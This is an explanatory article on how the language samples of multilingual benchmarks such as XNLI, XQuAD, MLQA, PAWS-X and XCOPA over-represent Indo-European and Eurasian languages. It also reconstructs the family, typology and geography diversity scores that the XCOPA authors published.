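# Language-family and geographic bias in multilingual language-understanding benchmarks

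## What is a multilingual benchmark, and when is its choice of languages biased?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers that researchers use to score and compare language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to interpret and produce language). A multilingual benchmark tests a model on the same kind of item in several languages. *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) became a standard one. Each item pairs a premise, such as "A woman is playing the violin on stage", with a hypothesis, such as "Someone is making music", and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Professional translators turned 2,500 English development items and 5,000 test items into fourteen other languages, so scores in Thai and French come from the same questions. Three other benchmarks from the same period test related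 skills. In XQuAD and MLQA, the model must find the answer to a question in a passage, and in PAWS-X it must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. In each of the four benchmarks, more than half the languages are Indo-European.

A multilingual benchmark gives a model one score per language, and papers commonly average these scores. In a mean over fifteen languages, each language has a weight of one fifteenth, however many people speak it, and the weight of a group of related languages is proportional to how many of them are included. The mean does not show this weighting, so it looks like a measurement of how well the model handles languages in general.

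To find out whether a model works across languages, researchers would ideally test it on all of them, as *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) points out. Nobody can collect good data on that scale, so a small sample has to stand for the rest. Many papers describe their sample as typologically diverse, meaning structurally varied, which implies that the results will hold for languages outside it. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) found 110 natural language processing papers that describe their languages this way. The median paper used eleven languages. English appeared in 63 of the papers and German in 60, and four papers did not name their languages.

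Many of the scores come from zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, in which researchers train a model on a task in one language, usually English, and test it in others without giving it any examples of the task there. They do this because labelled examples exist mostly in English, and Conneau and colleagues judged it unrealistic to collect them in every language. *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018) used an encoder, a network that turns a sentence in any of its languages into a list of numbers. For each English training pair, the researchers computed the list *p* for the premise and the list *h* for the hypothesis, and gave a classifier *p*, *h*, their product and the absolute difference between them. They tuned the classifier on English development items only, then applied it unchanged to every language in XNLI. If the encoder gives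 a Swahili sentence nearly the same numbers as its English translation, the classifier can label Swahili pairs without having been trained on any; otherwise, the Swahili score falls. The transfer is zero-shot only for the task, since the encoder has already learned from text in the test languages.

### Families, macro-areas and features

Linguists sort languages by descent, by place and by structure, and critics of benchmarks use all three.

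A language family is a group of languages that descend from one ancestor. German and Hindi both belong to the Indo-European family, and a trace of their shared ancestry survives in the German *Name* and the Hindi *nām*, which both mean "name". According to *About Languoids*, the editors of Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, group two languages together only when their similarities go beyond chance and are better explained by inheritance than by borrowing or universal tendencies. A language with no demonstrable relatives, such as Basque, is an isolate, in effect a family of one. Specialists revise these judgements. Many of them long took shared words as proof that three groups of languages in the north-west Amazon were related, but the favoured explanation is now borrowing, coincidence and errors in the data. A genus is a branch of a family no more than about 4,000 years old,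 such as Germanic or Slavic.

A macro-area is a region of roughly continental size. *Some principles on the use of macro-areas in typological comparison* (Hammarstroem and Donohue, 2014) proposed six, and Glottolog also uses six: Africa, Australia, Eurasia, North America, Papunesia (the islands of Southeast Asia and Oceania, without Australia) and South America. Glottolog requires each area to have at least 250 languages, then minimises the distances within areas and the length of the borders between them. Swahili, whose home is Tanzania, belongs to Africa, while German and Hindi both belong to Eurasia. Typologists use macro-areas to control for contact, because neighbouring languages borrow from one another whether or not they are related. The borders are partly conventional. An older division by the linguist Matthew Dryer puts every Semitic language in Africa, including those of Asia, so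 a benchmark that contains Arabic may have one more African language under Dryer's division than under Glottolog's.

A typological feature is a structural property on which languages differ, such as word order or where a language attaches its grammatical markers. English marks the plural at the end of a word (*chair*, *chairs*), while Swahili marks it at the front (*kiti*, *viti*). Dryer's *Prefixing vs. Suffixing in Inflectional Morphology*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), codes Swahili as "weakly prefixing", meaning that prefixes predominate but suffixes also occur. WALS's *Swahili* entry places the language in the Bantu genus of the Niger-Congo family.

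### How many languages, and whose

In March 2026, Glottolog listed 7,674 spoken first languages, including extinct ones such as Sumerian, in 246 families and 183 isolates. Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* gives 7,164 languages in use. The two catalogues differ far more in their family counts. Ethnologue's *What are the largest language families?* gives only 142, because its editors accept broader groupings. *Scaling Laws in Language Families* (dos Santos and Gomes, 2025), which uses Ethnologue's data, lists one Australian family of 193 languages, where stricter classifications recognise about twenty families. The linguist R. M. W. Dixon doubted that even Niger-Congo had been proved to be a single family. The number of families a benchmark covers therefore depends a little on the catalogue used.

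Indo-European is secure in every catalogue, and its position is peculiar. Humans Who Read Grammars' *Half of the world's languages are not Indo-European* (2017), a post by linguists correcting a popular article, used that year's Ethnologue to separate two figures that people often confuse. The family had 440 of 7,099 living languages, or 6.2%, and 46.3% of the world's speakers. Counts that take in extinct languages such as Hittite bring it to nearly 590 languages, which is still less than 8% of the total. The same 2017 data give these shares for some of the largest families:

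| Family | Languages | Share of languages | Share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niger-Congo | 1,526 | 21.5% | 6.9% |
| Austronesian | 1,224 | 17.2% | 4.9% |
| Trans-New Guinea | 478 | 6.7% | 0.05% |
| Sino-Tibetan | 452 | 6.4% | 20.4% |
| Indo-European | 440 | 6.2% | 46.3% |
| Afro-Asiatic | 366 | 5.2% | 6.7% |

The Niger-Congo and Austronesian families together contain nearly two fifths of all languages but about an eighth of all speakers. More than half the world's population speaks one of 23 languages.

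### Universe, frame and sample

Linguists had to work with small samples long before language models existed. Someone who wants to know whether a grammatical pattern is universal cannot study 7,000 languages either, partly because many have not been adequately described. In *Sampling for variety*, Miestamo, Bakker and Arppe (2016) set out the sampling terms that Alan Bell introduced in 1978. The universe is the whole class of objects under investigation, the frame is the investigator's means of access to that class, and the sample is the set of objects the investigator actually observes.

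A benchmark's universe is every language to which its users expect the results to apply. Its frame, the set of languages from which it can draw, is much smaller. Ploeger and colleagues, in their framework paper, borrow a distinction between a catalogue frame, the languages we know to exist, and a corpus frame, the languages for which we have usable material. A test of text processing must draw on the corpus frame. The sample is the ten or fifteen languages in the published test. Languages can drop out between the universe and the frame, or between the frame and the sample. Better selection can fix a poor sample from a good frame, but it can't add a language that has no text and no translator.

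Miestamo and colleagues note that migration and other events unrelated to grammar determined how large each language family is today. They also cite a rough estimate that some 233,000 languages have already disappeared. Because family sizes reflect these historical events, typologists who ask what a human language can be don't treat even the full list of living languages as neutral. Benchmark makers, however, can limit themselves to the languages people use now.

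A small example shows how four ways of drawing the sample differ. Suppose a team can test a model in only four languages, chosen from a sampling frame of ten. Five are Indo-European: German, Spanish, Russian, Hindi and Welsh. Swahili and Yoruba are Niger-Congo. Mandarin, Turkish and Cusco Quechua, a language of Peru, each belong to a separate family.

A random sample follows no criterion. If the team draws four languages at random from its list, half of which are Indo-European, about one draw in four will include at least three Indo-European languages. Random samples need to be large to be reliable, and even large ones reproduce any skew in the list they are drawn from.

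A convenience sample consists of languages for which data already exist. Here the team would probably choose German, Spanish, Russian and Mandarin. Few researchers call their selection a convenience sample, but the survey by Ploeger and colleagues suggests that the practice is common. Most papers gave no reason for their selection, and the most likely reason is availability. Several European languages appeared in more than fifty of the papers, while no language of the Americas appeared in more than ten.

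The languages in a probability sample should be as independent of one another as possible, so that each adds separate evidence. The team first sorts the frame into groups (stratification), then draws one language at random from each of four families, which might give Russian, Yoruba, Turkish and Quechua. Independence gets harder to keep as the sample grows. If the frame has five families, a sixth language must be related to one already chosen. Linguists accept some dependence for better coverage and commonly recommend about a hundred languages, several times as many as most benchmarks contain.

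A variety sample is meant to cover as many different structures as possible, including rare ones. The team might choose Welsh, which puts the verb first, Hindi, which puts it last, Swahili for its prefixes, and Mandarin because it has almost no inflection. Welsh and Hindi are related, which would count against choosing both in a probability sample, but here their difference in word order matters more. Turkish and Quechua are unrelated and spoken on different continents, but both put the verb last and build words with long strings of suffixes, so adding the second would contribute little. Four languages can cover only a small part of this variety, and Miestamo and colleagues warn that small samples catch rare features only by luck.

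Linguists have worked out formal procedures for both deliberate methods, probability sampling and variety sampling. A probability sample is suited to estimating how well a model does in general. A variety sample is better for finding the structures on which a model fails, but a model's mean score on it is hard to interpret because it overrepresents unusual languages.

### Two senses of bias

Bias can mean that the mix of languages in a benchmark differs from that of the world's languages. It can also mean that the benchmark's average score differs from the one a fairer sample would give. Critics often show the first kind of bias and assume the second, but whether the second follows depends on how models perform across languages.

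Let *w* be the Indo-European share of the sample and *t* the Indo-European share of the target, the population that the average is supposed to describe. Let *a* be the model's mean score on Indo-European languages and *b* its mean score on the others. The sample's average is *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*, the target's is *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*, and the difference between them is (*w* − *t*)(*a* − *b*). The sample's average is therefore wrong only if *w* differs from *t* and *a* differs from *b*.

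Suppose that, in the example above, a model scores 80% in every Indo-European language and 60% in every other. It averages 75% on the convenience sample (German, Spanish, Russian, Mandarin) and 65% on the probability sample (Russian, Yoruba, Turkish, Quechua). The share of Indo-European languages is 50 percentage points higher in the convenience sample, and multiplying that by the 20-point gap in scores gives the ten-point difference. If the model scored 70% in every language, the convenience sample would be just as lopsided, but its average would be correct. The formula also assumes that the languages tested are typical of their group. A sample with the right proportions will still overstate a model's performance if it takes the best-documented member of each family.

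The target *t* is also a choice. If three fifths of a benchmark's languages are Indo-European and the invented gap remains 20 points, the average is almost 11 points too high as a description of the world's languages, of which 6.2% are Indo-European. It is less than 3 points too high as a description of the world's speakers, of whom 46.3% have an Indo-European first language. A company that wants to know how well a method will work for most of its customers can defend the second target. But reporting how well a method works "across languages" implies the first, even if unintentionally.

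## Which languages do XNLI, XQuAD, MLQA and PAWS-X contain, and why those?

The four benchmarks contain seventeen languages in total, or eighteen with Romanian, which XQuAD added later. Nine of the seventeen are Indo-European, and Swahili is the only one that originated outside Eurasia. Every language in MLQA is also in XQuAD, and every language in the original XQuAD is also in XNLI, so testing on all three covers no more languages than testing on XNLI alone. PAWS-X adds only Japanese and Korean to XNLI's list. English, German, Spanish and Mandarin Chinese are in all four benchmarks.

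### How researchers built the benchmarks

XNLI extends MultiNLI, a large collection of English sentence pairs used to train models for the task. MultiNLI's test portion is private, so Conneau and colleagues collected new English pairs by the same procedure. They took 250 sentences from each of ten text sources, and crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each sentence, one for each possible answer. For the premise "You don't have to stay there", a worker wrote "You can leave", which follows. Four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority decided the label. Translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately so that no content from one would end up in the other, and the translated pairs kept the English labels. The benchmark has 112,500 pairs across fifteen languages.

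PAWS-X also consists of sentence pairs, but its English source was designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, assembled 108,463 English pairs that share most of their words and may or may not mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" use identical words, so a model that only counts shared words will wrongly call them paraphrases. The pairs were generated by swapping words automatically and by translating sentences into another language and back, and human raters judged each one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PAWS-X*, hired professional translators, all native speakers, to put 4,000 of the pairs drawn from Wikipedia into six languages, because they could not afford to translate all 16,000 available. Half of the 4,000 became the test set, which has just under 2,000 pairs per language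 after untranslatable ones were removed. Some of the sentences are strange because a program scrambled them. In one pair, Derek must become a vampire attacker to defeat Slovak in one sentence and defeat a vampire assassin to become Slovak in the other.

XQuAD is a translation of part of SQuAD, a question-answering data set with 107,785 questions on passages from 536 English Wikipedia articles (*Low-Resource Adaptation of Neural NLP Models*, 2020). Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, picked five paragraphs at random from each of the 48 articles in SQuAD's development set and paid professional translators to put the 240 paragraphs and their 1,190 questions into ten languages. For example, one question about a passage on steam engines asks for the usual source of heat for boiling the water, and the model must pick out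 the words "burning combustible materials" from the passage. The translators had to keep special symbols around each answer so that the researchers could locate it in every language.

MLQA (Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues, 2019) has the same kind of question, but its passages already existed in several languages, because translating whole passages would have been expensive and the results might have read unnaturally. A program searched Wikipedia articles on the same topic for sentences with the same meaning. It found 5.4 million matches between English and German, but only 1,340 sentences matched in all seven languages, and most of those were the opening sentence of an article or otherwise uninteresting. The team therefore settled for sentences that matched in English and three other languages.

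Crowd workers then wrote English questions whose answers lay in the matched sentences. Professional translators translated each question into the other languages and marked the answer in the existing article in that language. For example, a question about when the Angles migrated to Great Britain appears in English, German, Arabic and Vietnamese. MLQA has 12,738 questions in English and between 5,029 (German) and 6,006 (Vietnamese) in each other language, and about nine tenths of them are for testing. The passages are less independent of English than the method suggests, because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, volunteers had often translated the Wikipedia articles from English, so some of the matched sentences were already translations.

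### The reasons given for the languages

Researchers gave brief reasons for choosing their languages, or none. Conneau and colleagues note that the XNLI languages "span several language families" and that Swahili and Urdu bring in two languages with fewer resources, which explains two of the fifteen choices. Urdu adds no new language family, since it is one of nine Indo-European languages on the list and a very close relative of Hindi.

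Yang and colleagues call the six translated languages of PAWS-X "typologically distinct" without further explanation, although French and Spanish are both Romance languages. In discussing their results, they group Chinese, Japanese and Korean as one "CJK family". That label comes from computing, where the three scripts raise similar problems, but the languages belong to three separate language families. Two years later, *XTREME-R* (Ruder, Constant and colleagues, 2021) dropped PAWS-X from its updated collection of multilingual tests because models had little left to gain on it and it covered only a few languages that were not very diverse.

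Of the four, MLQA gives the most explicit reasons for its choice of languages. Lewis and colleagues wanted languages with different amounts of data, from different families and in different scripts. They picked six that show "a broad range of linguistic phenomena" and have a sufficiently large Wikipedia. The Wikipedia condition is a practical one, and *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020), which lists the number of Wikipedia articles in forty languages, allows a rough check on how much it explains. Hindi has the fewest articles of the MLQA languages, about 130,000. Indonesian, an Austronesian language, has about 510,000, and Tamil, a Dravidian one, has about 120,000. A threshold low enough to admit Hindi would have admitted Indonesian and very nearly Tamil. The method also needed matching sentences across languages, and perhaps there were too few in Tamil. But a shortage of text cannot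 be the whole reason why MLQA has no Austronesian language.

Artetxe and colleagues do not explain how they chose XQuAD's languages. The most likely explanation is that they took them from XNLI, since all eleven are XNLI languages and the multilingual model the team built for comparison had been trained on exactly XNLI's fifteen. They dropped French, Bulgarian, Urdu and Swahili, the only African language in XNLI. XNLI's list may also have influenced MLQA, since two of MLQA's authors, Ruty Rinott and Holger Schwenk, had worked on XNLI.

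Each team seems to have started from major languages with plenty of text and added variety where it could. All four made some effort to include languages from outside Europe, so none of the lists is a pure convenience sample, but none came from a sampling procedure either. The later lists repeat most of the languages in the first.

Romanian was added to XQuAD after the original paper. *Learning Disentangled Semantic Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2022) lists it among the translated languages, and *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) still uses both XNLI and XQuAD and lists twelve languages for XQuAD. Adding Romanian made XQuAD slightly more Indo-European.

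### The languages by family and macro-area

Multilingual data sets often come without a count of the language families they cover. For *A Measure for Transparent Comparison of Linguistic Diversity*, Samardžić, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) had to extract the language names from the data files and look up the families in Glottolog. Hu and colleagues provide the family and branch of the languages in these four benchmarks.

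Some languages have spread over several continents, so assigning languages to macro-areas requires a rule. *XCOPA* (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020) assigns such a language to the area of its standard variety. This puts English and Spanish in Eurasia, although most of their native speakers live in the Americas. Arabic is harder to place, but *XCOPA* gives XQuAD and MLQA a geography score of zero, which is possible only if it places Arabic in Eurasia with all their other languages.

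| Language | Family (branch) | Macro-area | XNLI | XQuAD | MLQA | PAWS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European (Germanic) | Eurasia | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| German | Indo-European (Germanic) | Eurasia | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Spanish | Indo-European (Romance) | Eurasia | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| French | Indo-European (Romance) | Eurasia | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Romanian | Indo-European (Romance) | Eurasia | | added later | | |
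| Russian | Indo-European (Slavic) | Eurasia | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Bulgarian | Indo-European (Slavic) | Eurasia | ✓ | | | |
| Greek | Indo-European (Greek) | Eurasia | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Hindi | Indo-European (Indo-Aryan) | Eurasia | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Urdu | Indo-European (Indo-Aryan) | Eurasia | ✓ | | | |
| Mandarin Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | Eurasia | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | Eurasia (Africa in Dryer's division) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
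| Vietnamese | Austroasiatic | Eurasia | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Thai | Kra-Dai | Eurasia | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Turkish | Turkic | Eurasia | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Swahili | Niger-Congo | Africa | ✓ | | | |
| Japanese | Japonic | Eurasia | | | | ✓ |
| Korean | Koreanic | Eurasia | | | | ✓ |
| **Languages** | | | 15 | 11 (now 12) | 7 | 7 |
| **Indo-European languages** | | | 9 | 6 (now 7) | 4 | 4 |
| **Families** | | | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

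Indo-European languages make up 60% of the languages in XNLI, 55% in the original XQuAD, and 57% in both MLQA and PAWS-X. These shares are about nine times the family's share of the world's languages, but only about ten percentage points above its share of the world's speakers. If Arabic counts as African, XNLI has two African languages and XQuAD and MLQA have one each. PAWS-X doesn't include Arabic, and all its languages are Eurasian.

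Every family other than Indo-European has exactly one language in each benchmark that includes it. Swahili is the only Niger-Congo language, for example, and Turkish the only Turkic one. If a model does badly in Swahili, XNLI can't show whether the problem is specific to Swahili or whether the model would do just as badly in Yoruba or Zulu. Only Indo-European has enough languages to compare within the family, and most of these are European. XNLI has nine, of which seven are European, and it includes no Armenian and no Iranian, Celtic or Baltic language. Samardžić and colleagues point out that languages in the same family can vary widely, since English and Armenian are both Indo-European but differ greatly in their sounds, word forms and word order.

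None of the four benchmarks contains a language native to the Americas, Australia or Papunesia. Together they cover nine families, a small fraction of the total in either catalogue. Austronesian and Trans-New Guinea, two of the largest families by number of languages, are absent, as is Dravidian. Few speakers and little written text could justify leaving out Trans-New Guinea, but not Austronesian, which includes Indonesian, Malay and Tagalog, or Dravidian, whose two largest languages, Telugu and Tamil, each have tens of millions of speakers.

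### What the test items are about

A list of languages does not show which parts of the world a data set describes. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of the countries represented in language data sets, found that the United States, the United Kingdom and India account for about half of the records for English, although people use the language in many more countries. The mismatch can be greater in a translated benchmark, because a German test set made from English sources may contain hardly anything about Germany.

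Conneau and colleagues translated XNLI's pairs because, if workers in each country had written their own hypotheses, the items might have differed in difficulty and style, making it impossible to tell whether a low score came from the language or from the items. They acknowledge that, as a result, the benchmark does not capture cultural differences. Nine of its ten text sources come from the Open American National Corpus, including telephone calls, government documents and the magazine *Slate*. The tenth is *Captain Blood*, a 1922 adventure novel. One of the Chinese items in the paper has a premise about how Americans will judge someone's performance as independent counsel, an American legal post. An MLQA question in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi asks for the names of two parts of the campus of the University of California, Los Angeles.

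Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2021), in *Dataset Geography*, devised a way to count how often cases like these occur. They used software to find the people, places and organisations in a text and match them to entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then used each entry to identify one or more countries. A person counts for the countries of birth, death and citizenship, a place for the country in which it lies, and an organisation for the country of its headquarters. For example, Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm and died in Princeton, counts for Germany and the United States. The researchers ignored states that no longer exist.

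From these matches they computed two simple figures for each data set. One is the share of entities that belong to countries where many people speak the language, and the other is the number of countries with no entity at all. They examined only the questions, not the passages. For English, the results were:

| Data set | Entities from English-speaking countries | Countries with no entity |
|---|---|---|
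| Natural Questions | 80% | 49 |
| SQuAD | 63% | 93 |
| TyDi-QA (English part) | 57% | 113 |
| MLQA | 53% | 80 |

Natural Questions consists of real Google search queries, and Faisal and colleagues consider it a good example of a representative data set for English. TyDi-QA is a multilingual benchmark with questions written separately in each language. MLQA leaves out fewer countries than SQuAD despite having about a tenth as many questions, probably because its English questions draw on 5,530 articles, ten times as many as SQuAD's. This fits with Lewis and colleagues' reading of 500 MLQA articles, in which they found topics from many cultures and world regions.

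Over half the entities in MLQA's questions belong to English-speaking countries. The German, Arabic and Vietnamese questions are translations of the same ones, so they have limited room for entities from Germany, Egypt or Vietnam. Faisal and colleagues therefore conclude that MLQA under-represents the speakers of all its languages except English. English speakers are not equally represented either, since Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa hardly appear in SQuAD, MLQA or the English part of TyDi-QA.

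The SQuAD figure applies only indirectly to XQuAD, because Faisal and colleagues measured SQuAD's large training set, while XQuAD uses 48 articles from the development set. Each of those articles supplies about 2% of the paragraphs, so a few unusual topics could change the share considerably. Faisal and colleagues did not measure XNLI or PAWS-X. XNLI's American sources make a similar skew likely, but its size is unknown.

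The researchers fitted a linear model to predict how many entities each country has from facts about the country. Gross domestic product (GDP) was the best single predictor, explaining 56% of the variation between countries in MLQA and 52% in SQuAD, compared with 32% and 28% for population. Adding population to a model that already included GDP and distance from the places where the language is mainly spoken made its predictions slightly worse.

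Faisal and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this evidence. Their method depends on software that makes mistakes, particularly in languages with little data. Wikidata probably has the same Western bias as Wikipedia, so it may miss local people and places and make a data set look less representative than it is. Countries are also a coarse unit. A data set full of references to Madrid and Paris would count as representative for Basque, because Basque speakers live in Spain and France. Part of the skew may also reflect what people would really ask, since people all over the world may be curious about rich and powerful countries. The researchers still see value in translated benchmarks, and consider MLQA extremely useful for comparing models across languages because every language has the same questions. But they object to using its scores to estimate how well a system would serve, for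 example, German speakers.

The evidence is mixed on whether the geography of the content affects scores. Faisal and colleagues sorted TyDi-QA questions by world region and compared models trained on TyDi-QA questions in the test language with models trained on English SQuAD and machine translations of it. In Telugu, the model trained on Telugu questions scored about the same on questions about Europe and Asia, 77 and 78 out of 100, while the model trained on SQuAD scored 64 on Europe and only 46 on Asia. This gap would be expected if models that learn from English-language content do worse on content from elsewhere.

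The other languages do not consistently show this pattern. In Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish and Korean, the SQuAD-trained model did better on questions about Asia than on questions about Europe. Some regional groups must also have been tiny, because in Bengali the two models scored 0 and 100 on questions about Oceania. The Telugu gap is large enough to take seriously, but it is one case out of nine languages, and it concerns the content of the training data. The study did not vary the content of the test questions while keeping language and difficulty the same.

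## How did the XCOPA authors score the diversity of these samples?

Ponti and colleagues scored the language samples of XNLI, XQuAD, MLQA and PAWS-X because they wanted their own benchmark, XCOPA, to cover a wider range of languages. XCOPA tests whether a model can pick out a plausible cause or effect. Given the premise "My eyes became red and puffy", for example, the model must decide whether the cause was sobbing or laughing. The 600 items per language come from COPA, an older English data set. One carefully chosen translator for each of eleven languages translated them and was free to replace ideas that would sound foreign, so "faucet" became "pipe" in Tamil and Haitian Creole. The work took 12 to 20 hours per language at an average of £15 an hour, or roughly £180 to £300 in wages.

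### The argument against data-rich samples

Ponti and colleagues treat a multilingual benchmark as an estimate of how well a model can be expected to perform across languages. A team can choose its languages by how much digital text each has or by the range of languages people speak around the world, and Ponti and colleagues reject the first method. Languages with plenty of text tend to belong to the same few families and areas, and models transfer what they have learned more easily between such languages, so a sample of them gives an estimate that is too high.

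The two premises correspond to the two factors in the formula (*w* − *t*)(*a* − *b*). If data-rich languages cluster in a few families, *w* is greater than *t*, and if relatedness helps transfer, *a* is greater than *b*. The lists of languages in the four benchmarks show this clustering. Ponti and colleagues cite earlier studies for the effect of relatedness, but their own results only partly fit it. They took XLM-R Large, a model pretrained on text in about a hundred languages, and trained it on the task in English. It then answered 72.6% of the Italian items correctly, but 74.4% of the Turkish and 78.6% of the Mandarin ones. With 500 test items per language, a two-point difference could be chance, but a six-point difference is less likely to be. Ponti and colleagues suggest that Mandarin and Thai suffer less interference from similar-looking words in other languages because few languages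 share their scripts. Scores stayed close to guessing in Haitian Creole and Quechua, which were missing from the models' original training text.

A probability sample would be the natural way to correct a biased estimate of expected performance. Ponti and colleagues chose a variety sample instead, so that scores would also reflect a model's robustness to features unlikely to appear in its training data. This fits awkwardly with their argument, because the average of a sample weighted towards unusual languages is no better a guide to expected performance, although it is probably biased in the opposite direction. XCOPA's mean is easier to defend as a stress test. Ponti and colleagues did at least make their choice explicit, which Ploeger and colleagues found to be rare in their survey.

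### The typology, family and geography indices

Ponti and colleagues proposed three scores for comparing samples, and they describe these as simple, interpretable and independent of sample size. Two of them use entropy, a measure of how evenly a sample is spread over categories. If the categories have shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when every language falls into one category and highest when all categories have equal shares. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give values about 0.69 times as large.

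The typology index uses 103 yes-or-no features of each language, which Ponti and colleagues took from URIEL, a database that turns linguistic catalogues such as WALS into numbers. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of the split between languages that have it and languages that lack it, and the index is the mean of the 103 entropies. In the variety sample of Welsh, Hindi, Swahili and Mandarin, for example, the verb normally comes after its object in Hindi and before it in the other three, so the shares are 1/4 and 3/4 and the entropy is 0.81 bits. An even split would give 1 bit, and four languages with the same order would give 0.

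The family index is the number of distinct families divided by the number of languages. The geography index is the entropy of the sample over the six macro-areas. Ponti and colleagues published these scores:

| | Range given | XCOPA | TyDi-QA | XNLI | XQuAD | MLQA | PAWS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typology | 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Family | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
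| Geography | 0 to ln 6 | 1.67 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XCOPA comes first in every row, tied with TyDi-QA on typology. This is partly because Ponti and colleagues selected its languages to maximise these same indices.

XCOPA scores only 0.02 higher than XNLI on typology, although it covers five macro-areas to XNLI's two and has no large block of Indo-European languages. The choice of features may partly explain this small gap. Samardžić and colleagues, who recomputed the index, identify all 103 features as syntactic and note that URIEL's software offers none for word structure, so Turkish suffixes and Swahili prefixes add nothing to the score. The software also fills in about 40% of the values it returns by copying them from the closest language with a known value, which can make a poorly described language look more like its neighbours than it is. Ponti and colleagues do not explain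 how they treated missing values. Their typology scores are probably in natural units, since Samardžić and colleagues obtained 0.56 for XNLI in bits.

### Recomputing the family and geography scores

Ploeger and colleagues complain that Ponti and colleagues supplied neither code nor a clear description of how they calculated the indices. The family and geography calculations can be reconstructed from the published scores and the lists of languages. The calculations below are reconstructed this way, and only the figures marked as published come from Ponti and colleagues.

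XNLI has fifteen languages from seven families. Seven divided by fifteen is 0.47, but the published score is 0.5. The two agree if English is left out, because French, German and the others still represent Indo-European, so the sample keeps its seven families and has only fourteen languages. The same step reproduces the other scores:

| | Families | Languages without English | Family index without English | Published | Family index with English |
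|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 11 | 11 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.92 |
| TyDi-QA | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| XNLI | 7 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| XQuAD | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| MLQA | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| PAWS-X | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The published 0.66 is two thirds truncated to two decimal places. Apart from English, TyDi-QA contains Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, and only Bengali and Russian share a family.

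Ponti and colleagues do not mention leaving out English. Elsewhere in the paper, they exclude it when they count ten languages for XQuAD and six for PAWS-X, but include it when they count seven for MLQA and eleven for TyDi-QA. The omission can reasonably be defended because English is the training language in zero-shot transfer, so an English score does not test transfer. But the XNLI averages that Ploeger and colleagues took from XTREME-R cover all fifteen languages, including English, and the lower figure in the last column gives the diversity of the sample behind such an average. The benchmarks rank in the same order with or without English.

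For the geography index, each language needs a macro-area. Ponti and colleagues state that Haitian Creole belongs to North America and Quechua to South America. PHOIBLE's *Indonesian*, an entry in a database of speech sounds, gives Papunesia. Swahili is African, and under their rule of following the standard variety, everything else falls in Eurasia. XNLI without English then has thirteen Eurasian languages and one African one, and its entropy is

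(13/14) log(14/13) + (1/14) log 14

In base-2 logarithms this is 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37, the published score. In natural logarithms it is 0.26. Only base 2 reproduces the published row:

| | Languages outside Eurasia | Entropy in bits | Entropy in natural units | Published | Bits if Arabic is African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 4 of 11, each in a different area | 1.67 | 1.16 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
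| TyDi-QA | 2 of 10, in different areas | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| XNLI | 1 of 14 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| XQuAD | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| MLQA | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| PAWS-X | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XCOPA's score of 1.67 is in bits, so it is about 65% of the maximum, 2.58. A sample spread evenly over slightly more than three areas would score the same. Ponti and colleagues give the range in natural units, as 0 to ln 6 (1.79), which makes the score look like 93% of the maximum. Seven of the eleven languages are Eurasian and none is Australian. The most even spread possible with eleven languages would score 2.55.

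The last column of the table shows that the geography scores depend on whether Arabic counts as African. If it does, as in Dryer's older division, XQuAD and MLQA no longer score zero, and MLQA, with one African language in six, moves above XNLI, with two in fourteen.

### How the scores depend on sample size

The family index ranks the four older benchmarks in the reverse order of the typology index. XNLI has the highest typology score and the lowest family score, while MLQA and PAWS-X have the lowest typology scores and share the highest family score. Yet XNLI contains every language in MLQA and eight more. Thai, Turkish and Swahili each add a family, but French, Greek, Bulgarian, Russian and Urdu add none. XNLI therefore has seven families among fourteen languages and scores 0.5, while MLQA has four among six and scores 0.67.

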